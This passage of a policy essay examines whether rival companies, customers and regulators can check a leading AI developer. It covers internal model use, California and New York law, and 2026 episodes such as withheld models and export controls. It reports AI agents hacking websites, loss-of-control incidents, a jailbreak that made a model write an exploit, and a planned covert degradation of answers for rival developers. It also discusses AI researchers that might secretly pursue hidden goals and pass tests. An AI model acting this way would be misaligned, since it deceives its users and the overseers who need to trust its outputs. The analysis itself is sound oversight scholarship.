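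Chinese companies make up much of the shortfall with imported, smuggled or rented foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects American-designed chips to supply about 65% of China's AI computing in 2027, and wants the US government to tighten the rules. Anthropic also wants tighter rules, and argues that closing the loopholes could give the United States and its allies a lasting lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic bases its case on national security, and it may be right about that. But the same policy would also put Anthropic further ahead of the Chinese companies whose competition now holds down its prices.

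### When AI speeds up the research

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, accepts that the top companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She argues that this could stop being reassuring once AI does most of the work of improving AI, because much more would happen in each month. The arithmetic is simple:

lead in progress = months ahead × speed of research

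If research runs ten times faster, a company three months ahead of its rivals leads by as much progress as would normally take 30 months. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a rough way to convert months of progress into ability.

| Speed of research | A three-month lead, in months of old-pace progress | In index points (illustrative) |
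|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3.5 |
| Twice normal | 6 | 7 |
| Ten times normal | 30 | 35 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores about 33 points higher in Epoch AI's data than the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the bottom row, the leader would therefore have something like GPT-5.5 Pro while its nearest rival had GPT-4. The middle row may be closer to the present, since the independent evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The tenfold speed is an assumption, and nobody knows whether an index point will mean the same thing at much higher ability.

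The size of the lead also depends on when the followers speed up. Suppose a laboratory's research becomes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there three months before its rival. In those three months the leader makes 30 months of progress at the old pace, while the rival only reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The rival then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing at 30 months of old-pace progress.

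If the rival never speeds up, perhaps because it lacks the chips, the gap keeps growing. A year after the leader's take-off, the rival would be 111 months behind, or more than nine years, measured at the pace of progress before take-off.

But both laboratories might speed up on the same day, for example if the leader sells its research AI to everyone. The rival would still be behind by three months of progress at the old pace, but working ten times faster, it would cover that in about nine days. The lead therefore widens as Cotra describes only if the leader benefits from faster research before its rivals do. A company can get this head start by keeping the model to itself or by selling a version that is worse at AI research. *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that Anthropic planned to covertly limit Claude Fable 5 in this way for people developing competing AI, but dropped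 the plan.

So far the two leading laboratories seem to be speeding up at roughly the same time. Zvi also covers evidence that research is accelerating at OpenAI. A developer with a fraction of the leaders' chips may not be able to keep up.

Even a huge lead could be brief. If the leader's AI stops improving, a rival on the same path reaches its level three months later. Whether the leader can escape every other check in three months depends on what it does with the time. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with exclusive access to superintelligent labour could quickly develop weapons that threaten the US military. Three months seems short for that, since weapons need factories and testing as well as designs, but breaking into other people's computers requires neither factories nor testing.

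### What keeps followers close

Followers can copy the leader through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. This is much cheaper than discovering everything again. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in training computing should be worth a lead of about 13 months. It concludes that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half, to about six and a half months, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*. Some of the copying breaks the sellers' rules. In October, OpenAI fixed a flaw in its developer service after what Zvi describes as massive fraudulent distillation.

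Distillation can keep a rival close behind the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake because it needs a better model to copy from. It works only while the leader lets people use its model. By the institute's figures, a leader that stopped all copying might see its lead grow from six and a half months towards 13. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, argues that heavy reliance on distillation also limits how capable the follower's models can become.

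Knowledge also leaks through people. Epoch AI considers hiring, along with distillation, as a way for followers to keep up. Researchers who change jobs take with them years of experience of what works and what fails, and no software safeguard can block that. Hiring may matter less if AI does most of the research, because fewer people will know the secrets and competitors can't hire the leader's AI.

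A laboratory that publishes a method helps all its rivals at once. Anthropic, Google and Moonshot can now use OpenAI's faster way to multiply matrices, but OpenAI could have kept it secret.

A shortage of computing power could slow the leader, since AI researchers have to test their ideas on hardware. A thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. That makes a tenfold speed-up harder to reach, but it doesn't necessarily help the followers. Chip shortages already slow Chinese laboratories' cycles of trial and improvement, according to Gradient Flow. If chips become the main limit on progress, the company with the most chips gains an advantage.

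Some economists think that AI will end up with one supplier even without an intelligence explosion, because it is a natural monopoly. This is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several could, such as a railway between two towns. Goldstein and Salib (2026) set out this argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* before rejecting it. Like a railway, a frontier model is expensive to build but cheap to run. A company with more users also collects more data, which improves its model and attracts more users. The market also has few firms already.

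In *Plural AI*, the technologist Naam (2026) also rejects the idea. He argues that customers can switch between AI models with almost no trouble, whereas leaving an operating system such as Windows means replacing programs and learning new habits. In his view, several competing closed laboratories are already much safer than one, and open-weight models add further protection. He predicts in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* that AI will be "hyper-competitive, democratized, and plural".

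The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Naam. Training costs are enormous, yet several companies pay them, and the price cuts in November are hard to reconcile with a monopoly. But Naam's argument is about whether customers can switch to another company, while Cotra's is about whether any other company will have a comparable product. Switching can be free but useless if the alternative is 30 months behind. Even if AI is not a natural monopoly, one company could still have abilities that no rival has during the few months that matter most.

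### The cost of a close race

If close rivals are a check, governments might try to keep several companies level. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and she worries more that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make sure its AI is safe. A laboratory with a year's lead can spend three months on extra tests and still be ahead, but one with a three-week lead would lose first place. On this view, the competition that restrains a company's owners also makes the AI itself more likely to escape control.

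Close competition doesn't always stop a laboratory from being cautious. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI pulled a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as the company intended. At the time, OpenAI was level with Anthropic, and Google was catching up. However, OpenAI could still offer customers a cheaper new model, and it had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks. A six-month delay would be a much harder test of its caution.

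One remedy is for the laboratories to slow down or raise their standards together, so that none falls behind. A White House accord that autumn gave them the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined four other large companies in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Both steps seem sensible, but companies that meet regularly to agree on safety can also learn each other's views on regulation, outside inspectors or the release of powerful models.

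Rival laboratories may not need to meet to act in their common interest. A few companies that buy the same chips, hire from the same small group of researchers and face the same regulators have many of the same interests. OpenAI has a strong reason to expose a dangerous flaw in Claude, but much less reason to complain about a practice that it follows too. Naam would like laboratories to use their AI systems to check one another's. This would catch many mistakes, but Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the inspecting AI might have the same fault as the system it inspects.

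Rivalry is therefore least effective at preventing actions that suit all the leading companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their best models for internal use, they could remain equally capable, and their customers would have no better model to switch to.

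## Which checks are lost when a company keeps its best model to itself?

A company that doesn't sell its best model gets no customer complaints about it. Premise 4 of the argument is that withholding a model reduces outsiders' information about the company, their leverage over it, and their ability compared with its own. But most of the damage comes from the company's decisions about whether to use the model itself and whether to tell anyone what it can do.

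### One model, sold or kept

Suppose a large laboratory finishes a model in January and starts selling it in March. California's SB 53 requires it to publish a report by the day of release. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, shows that the report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. Rivals and testing companies run their own comparisons as soon as they can buy access. Over the next few weeks, users find faults the developer never looked for, and reporters can try the model and talk to people it has harmed. A customer who loses money because of it may sue, and anyone who dislikes it can buy from someone else.

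Selling a model also gives outsiders a fixed version to judge. Kwon and Casper note that customers want a product that behaves consistently, so companies sell distinct versions. If a tester finds a flaw in one, everyone knows which model has it. Inside the company, engineers can retrain the model on the company's own code, connect it to other AI systems and split it into variants for different jobs, without having to name or date any of these changes.

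Now suppose the laboratory never sells the model, and its staff start using it in January.

| Who might check it | If the company sells the model | If only its staff use it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Strangers can complain in public or leave | Employees can object, mostly in private |
| Independent testers | Anyone with an account can run tests | Only testers the company invites |
| Press | Reporters can try the model and interview users | Reporters depend on leaks and announcements |
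| Rivals | They can measure the model and copy from its answers | They hear rumours and hire former staff |
| Courts | Users can sue over a faulty product | People can sue only if the company's own use harms them |
| Regulators | They and the public get a report by the day of release | They get confidential summaries, where the law requires any |

Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the point when they write that internal use produces none of the usual signals. OpenAI's proofs in September revealed a good deal about a mathematical model that nobody outside the company could use. Accidents can also reveal internal models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of AI to a limited extent, all of them during internal use. AI agents have tried to hack government websites and other companies,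 and the targets can notice and complain. But outsiders learn very little from these successes and accidents about how a company ordinarily uses its model.

Ordinary internal use of a model can affect a lot of people. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's plan to have his company's model, Grok, read every post and watch every video on his social network (over 100 million a day) and match them to users. Users would see the results in their feeds but couldn't test the system that chose them.

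Some other industries give officials access long before a product reaches the market. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, and drug companies must send regulators detailed trial plans before testing begins. So outsiders lose information about an internal AI model partly because legislators tied most disclosure requirements to release, which they can change.

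### What the law requires for internal use

Kwon and Casper examined the AI rules in the European Union, California and New York as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. First, the rules are often unclear about whether they cover internal use. Second, companies assess their systems at particular moments, although the systems keep changing. Third, regulators don't have enough information to know what to ask.

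European law seems to cover companies' internal use of AI most widely, at least as written. The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, and the main exemption is for systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research. A laboratory that uses AI to develop its next product probably can't claim it. The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, apply when a company places a model on the market. But one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that precede the rules) treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this covers most models that companies use internally, though the boundaries are untested.

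In California, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and only deployment triggers the public report. The law covers internal use through a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which large developers must publish. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the framework has to cover models that only employees use, including the danger that a model gets around the company's own oversight. It must also say how the company reviews its precautions before it uses a model "extensively" inside. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, repeats most of this wording. Neither law defines "extensively", so the company makes the first judgment about whether, for example, daily use by fifty engineers counts.

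California's definition does cover some withheld models. If a company lets forty selected businesses use a model for real work, it has made the model available to third parties, so it must publish a report even though the public can't buy the model. It doesn't have to publish one if it gives outsiders access mainly to evaluate the model.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it has had nothing new to disclose. The EU's code of practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, requires an updated report when a model's abilities change materially, for instance because it has more tools or more computing power to run on, but the company decides which changes are material.

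California and New York also require developers to submit summaries of internal use, by default every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree. If AI made research ten times faster, a model could improve as much between two quarterly summaries as it normally would in 30 months.

Even a summary submitted on time may not contain much. Both states ask only for summaries of risk assessments, not the test results behind them, and neither law sets up an independent way to verify the summaries. The public can't read them either. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

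In Europe, the most detailed document a developer must produce is a Model Report, due when the developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, regulators mostly receive a high-level description of the company's procedures. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe the detailed report as well, and a determined regulator could argue that.

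Regulators also need to know which companies to ask, and have some idea of what to ask for, before they can demand detailed evidence. New York makes large developers register, so the regulator knows whom to ask, but the register doesn't list the models those companies use internally.

Since January, several American states have moved towards outside checks. SB 53 is now in force, and California's governor signed two more laws in September. One creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other sets up a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois will add independent audits at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, and a new centre at Binghamton University will help New York review the safety frameworks that companies submit. New York's governor signed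 the final version of the RAISE Act in March, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state has already opened its registration portal and set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to strengthen how it evaluates AI and to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. A bill in New York would address both points by requiring annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI carries out, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The bill would also allow fines of up to $3 million per day. New York's existing Act caps the fine for a repeat violation at $3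 million in total, a small sum for a company that can arrange $63 billion of debt.

The present laws would leave a gap even if every company obeyed them. Their duties about internal use apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. An independent company that withheld all its models and sold nothing could fall below that threshold, however powerful its models were. The New York bill would close this gap by also covering any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

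The other weakness, which matters more for a company's power over everyone else, is that both states define catastrophic risk narrowly. It is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A company that used its model to outmanoeuvre every competitor and opposing lobbyist would create none of these risks, so it could leave this out of its quarterly summaries and still comply.

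### A few dozen people in the know

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the most important decisions about AI to be made quickly and in private. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he thinks that when a company first builds an AI as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work, by default only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff will know about it for some months. They will use it to build even better systems. A few dozen people will have to work out whether the AI is trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials will read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

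Kokotajlo draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments about AI, with fewer calculations and more speculation. He expects few outside experts to take part, because each one might leak information.

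The company's leaders would have several reasons to hide their progress. Publicity might cause a backlash, make competitors race harder, or lead the government to slow the company down or close the project. The people who ran the Manhattan Project kept it from Congress partly because they feared it would cut off funding.

Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the President, though, even if its leaders want power for themselves. If the President doesn't know, an employee who reports the project to the White House might get it shut down. But if the company has already told the President that the technology is dangerous and must stay out of Chinese hands, the same employee looks like a traitor. The President, who is best placed to stop the company, could then help it prevent leaks and discredit anyone who talked.

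Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought openness would start an intense race, which somebody reckless might win, and that the best protection was for good people to build superintelligence first. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. China would probably find out through spying, much as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did, so secrecy would mainly keep the American public from knowing.

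A company can tell the public what its latest systems can do without letting terrorists download them. He had also overlooked this option when he treated openness as a choice between publishing a model's weights and disclosing nothing. He now has less faith in good people, too. Leaders who had made reckless decisions in the rush might fear a trial if they gave up power, and they could ask a very capable AI how to avoid one.

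One reader commenting on Kokotajlo's post objects that whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold the power, and telling other people about the AI doesn't change who chooses. If the company informs the President, the power may move to the President. This is a good reason to doubt that publicity is enough. But legislators, judges and voters can't act on something they have never heard of, so they need publicity even if it doesn't guarantee they will succeed.

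Events in 2026 fit Kokotajlo's forecast only in part. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically took three to nine months to announce a new frontier capability. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and announced it in April, less than three months later. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also publish some figures on how much of their research is now done by AI. However, he forecast deeper secrecy for the period after AI can replace the researchers, when a company would have more to hide and fewer people who could reveal it.

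### A growing gap between internal and public models

A common safety measure is to test a finished model and keep it from the public until it passes. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, tentatively argues against doing this unless the company also slows down its internal use and development. Otherwise the company keeps using the model and builds a better one while the public waits.

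The faster research moves, the further a delayed release leaves the public behind the company's newest work. At the recent pace, a four-month delay leaves the public about 5 points further behind on Epoch AI's index. If research ran ten times faster, the same delay would leave it about 47 points further behind. A four-month safety test therefore matters little at the recent pace, but at the faster pace it would keep the public several generations behind.

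The post describes AI development as a cycle in which a company uses one AI internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new AI or sets it to work on the next. The AI that does the research shapes its successor's goals. If it secretly serves a few people, or its own purposes, the successor may do so too, and could be very good at passing tests. The decisive moment is therefore when AI takes over the research inside the company. Most people picture the disaster happening later, when a company releases an AI that is able to take over, but an inspection just before public release comes too late.

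That moment may be close. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. People still set the overall direction and make the biggest decisions, but they look at very little of the rest. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week for possible harm, and staff read about 50 of them. Anthropic chose to publish these numbers, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies disclose such figures sporadically and measure them in different ways, and that the reports companies publish with new models don't cover how they organise their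 research.

Much of the post is about AI that pursues its own goals, but part of its case also applies to companies whose AI is perfectly obedient. If other people can use the same model, the company has less of an advantage over them, whatever goals the model has. The post suggests that when a model can do most AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it for its own research, which would reverse the usual order. Companies seem unlikely to do this voluntarily, because they would lose the head start that makes the research valuable to them.

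The post acknowledges that early release can increase misuse in the short term, and it leaves the overall balance uncertain. It probably overstates the risk from SB 53, which it lists among the laws that could delay release and so widen the gap. That law mainly requires a report before release, and the reports that companies already publish with their models count. An approval process that took months would be a much better example.

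### What withholding costs the company

A company that withholds its best model gives up sales, which ought to limit how long it does so. It can still sell its next-best model, so it loses only the extra money the best one would have brought in. That loss is severe if customers leave for a rival that sells something better than the next-best model, but most customers stay if no rival comes close. Lost revenue therefore restrains a company least when its lead is largest. A company with no rivals might even profit from withholding, as the sole developer did in the bookkeeping example.

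Withholding a model also keeps rivals from using it in their own research or training their models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as perhaps the best argument for delay, since public models speed up AI research everywhere and shrink the leader's lead. A smaller lead is a loss if the leader is unusually careful and would have used the extra time to work on safety, but it's a benefit to anyone who wants outsiders to be able to restrain the leader.

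A company could compromise by giving approved outsiders access to the model. According to the post, this misses most of the benefits, because wide use reveals more about what a model can do and makes society more aware of it. Approved testers also depend on the company's goodwill, and they can't punish it by switching to a competitor. But a few good testers could still restore much of the lost information, as long as the company let them publish what they found. For example, they could disprove a false claim that its internal model was no better at hacking than the one on sale. Kokotajlo would go much further and give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to internal models.

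Delaying release could also be a step towards slowing everything down. A government that has delayed a product launch might find it easier to restrict internal use next time, and *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that this is quite possible. Its author hopes that people who support delay for this reason will acknowledge it, at least to themselves. But a company that has kept a dangerous model from the public may feel it has done its duty and continue to use the model internally.

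### Withholding a model without using or hiding it

A company that finds a model too dangerous to sell could put it in storage and publish the reasons. The public would go without a product, but outsiders would know about the model and could check the company about as well as before.

Suppose the company uses the model instead, and regularly publishes what the model can do and which jobs it does. Legislators can then hold hearings, rivals can change their plans, and customers who object can stop buying the company's other products. But the company's lawyers, researchers and lobbyists still have better AI than anyone they face. Publishing this information doesn't remove that advantage, which grows if the model is also building its successor.

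If the company uses the model in secret, outsiders have the same disadvantage but don't know about it. A regulator may have all the legal powers it needs but see no reason to use them. Customers may keep paying for the older model, which funds the work that will leave them further behind.

Premise 4 is therefore mistaken about which decision causes the problem. Keeping a model off the market removes a product and the scrutiny that comes with it, but the company gains an advantage over its overseers only by using the model, and it can keep them from responding only by hiding what it does. In practice, outsiders can't tell a model in storage from one in secret use. The company has already paid to train the model, and the more capable it is, the more tempted the company will be to use it. To convince people that its model was idle, a company would have to let outsiders in to check.

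## What happened when models and findings were withheld in 2026?

In April 2026, Anthropic let about 50 outside organisations use a model that it would not sell to the public. Over the next eight months, it weakened some of a public model's answers without telling users, took two models offline to comply with a government order and, along with OpenAI, kept some discoveries about encryption secret. None of these models was a superintelligence, so the cases can't settle whether outsiders could restrain a company that had one. But they show who objected, how fast the company responded and how much it changed.

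### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Claude Mythos Preview in March, when Fortune reported its existence after a data leak, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave its reason for withholding it in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so criminals or hostile states could do serious damage with it.

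In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the mistake.

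Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers got hold of a similar model. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June it began adding about 150 more organisations. By then, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

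Google, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, therefore had access to a model that the public couldn't buy. But Anthropic chose the partners and gave them the model so they could inspect their own software, not Anthropic.

### Danger, cost or marketing?

Most people had to take Anthropic's word for how dangerous the model was. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that the company was announcing a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself".

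The British government's AI Security Institute was able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes continued improvement on short hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The institute has no stake in Anthropic's sales, so its results are better evidence than the company's announcement.

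In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether sceptics were right to call the danger exaggerated. Some of them had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had been launched without leading to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, which means turning them into working attacks, and about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at discovering flaws in practice.

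The model's ability to find flaws was hard to judge because the partners were searching much harder than anyone had before. Suppose, hypothetically, that an older model finds one serious flaw for every $20,000 of computing. Spending $100 million on it would turn up 5,000 flaws. A large count therefore shows that the project was useful, but not necessarily that the model was exceptional.

Epoch AI's finding still gives some support to Anthropic's caution. The clearest improvement was in building working exploits, which attackers need, whereas defenders can often repair a flaw once they know where it is. But a model seven months ahead of the trend in April would be ordinary by November, so withholding it gave defenders a few months to prepare at best.

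There are also less noble explanations for the decision:

- **Computing costs.** Anthropic charged partners who had used up their credits $25 per million tokens sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it wrote. Two months later it charged $10 and $50, less than half as much, for a stronger model. If the first price reflected the cost of running the model, Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to everyone.

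- **Protection from copying.** Withholding a model also prevents distillation, and Anthropic had already identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude.
- **Marketing.** Sam Altman compared Anthropic to a company that announces it has built a bomb and then offers: "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million." Ng quotes the remark in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but his point about the incentive is fair.

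These explanations could all be true, and the danger could also be real. Marketing alone is a poor explanation, because Anthropic later put safeguards on its public model that annoyed paying customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because the safeguards interrupted them. In September, Anthropic cut interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, and some users could expect roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Customers had helped to loosen the safeguards in about three months, but only on a model they could buy.

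### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, while the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Fable comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If someone asks Fable about hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be copying it through distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

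Another restriction came without notice to users. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the blogger Willison (2026) quotes the original wording of Fable's system card, a 319-page report on the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, Anthropic would make Fable less effective when users asked for help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, and these limits would "not be visible to the user".

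Anthropic said it could do this by altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity while it worked, or retraining a small part of the model. Fable would still answer, but less well than it could have. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The hidden limits applied to frontier AI development, whether or not the user was copying Claude. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) explains that the company feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the hidden limits as a safeguard against distillation, but Anthropic's original text lists distillation among the restrictions that users could see.

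Researchers began protesting within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, calling the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, complained that the limits would hamper medical research that involves building AI.

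Anthropic walked back the policy on 10 June, the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests. It had wanted to release the model quickly, and now said it had made the wrong trade-off.

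The protest made the restriction visible but didn't remove it. Opus 4.8 now answers the flagged requests, and users know when it does. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, had asked for much more. He wanted the company with the best model to agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could (Fortune, 2026). That would have removed the advantage Anthropic gained from using the model internally. Anthropic instead gave AI a growing share of its own research.

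Anthropic's internal checks hadn't prevented the policy. Before the launch, staff interviewed Mythos 5 about the hidden limits, and the model raised concerns that the company considered largely resolved. Outsiders got Anthropic to change the policy in a day, but they knew about it only because the company had described it in the system card. Without that disclosure, a researcher who got a poor answer would probably have blamed the model or the question.

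### Eighteen days of export controls

The Trump administration had favoured light regulation of AI until Mythos Preview appeared, according to the Stimson Center. On 2 June the administration issued an executive order that set up a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic had worked with officials for weeks as they developed this approach. Its decision to withhold a model had therefore drawn the government further into decisions about model releases.

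Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended access for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

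Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It agreed the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

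The jailbreak came from Amazon, a Glasswing partner that sells access to Claude. Its researchers had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, so someone can get past them without reaching anything dangerous. The company says Amazon's method did only this, though it had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. If its account is correct, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people while doing little to hinder attackers.

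On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were over 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale might make the next government decision less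 arbitrary, although the companies the government is supposed to oversee would be helping to write it.

No customer or rival had made Anthropic do anything so drastic so quickly. But a forceful check can still be a bad one. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The Stimson Center worries that governments could use safety powers to discipline companies that defy them, which is hard to rule out when the government doesn't explain its reasons.

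The order also did little to restrict internal use. According to Anthropic, it barred the company's foreign employees from using the models but not its American employees. The public lost access for more than two weeks while some of Anthropic's staff could legally keep using the models, so government action widened the gap between internal and public access during that time.

Foreign users had no say in any of this. Ng reports that the episode led many governments, including American allies, to discuss how to get AI that nobody else could switch off. Those plans might eventually weaken American companies' hold on the market, but they couldn't restore anyone's access in June.

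### Weaknesses in encryption

In the autumn, the dispute moved from models to what they had discovered. On 16 October, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had worked out the long-unexplained origin of some numbers behind widely used American encryption standards. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government communications and also spies on foreign ones, had supplied the numbers without explanation, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from a clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less likely. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result, so people didn't have to trust Anthropic or the NSA.

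Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses that they shared with the government but didn't publish. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted a small team to work with it on any further research.

The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

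There is a good case for some secrecy here. Unlike a model, which a company can release with safeguards, a published method of breaking a code can't be taken back, and engineers may need months or years to replace the encryption in banks, phones and power stations. But they also need to know what to replace, and independent cryptographers can't judge how urgent the problem is without seeing the findings.

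The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign laboratory finds the same weakness, a pause in America only delays the defence.

The NSA is an awkward overseer here because it might want to use a secret weakness against foreign targets. Its request would have limited the companies but also left fewer people able to check either the companies or the agency.

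### Did the public lose the best model for good?

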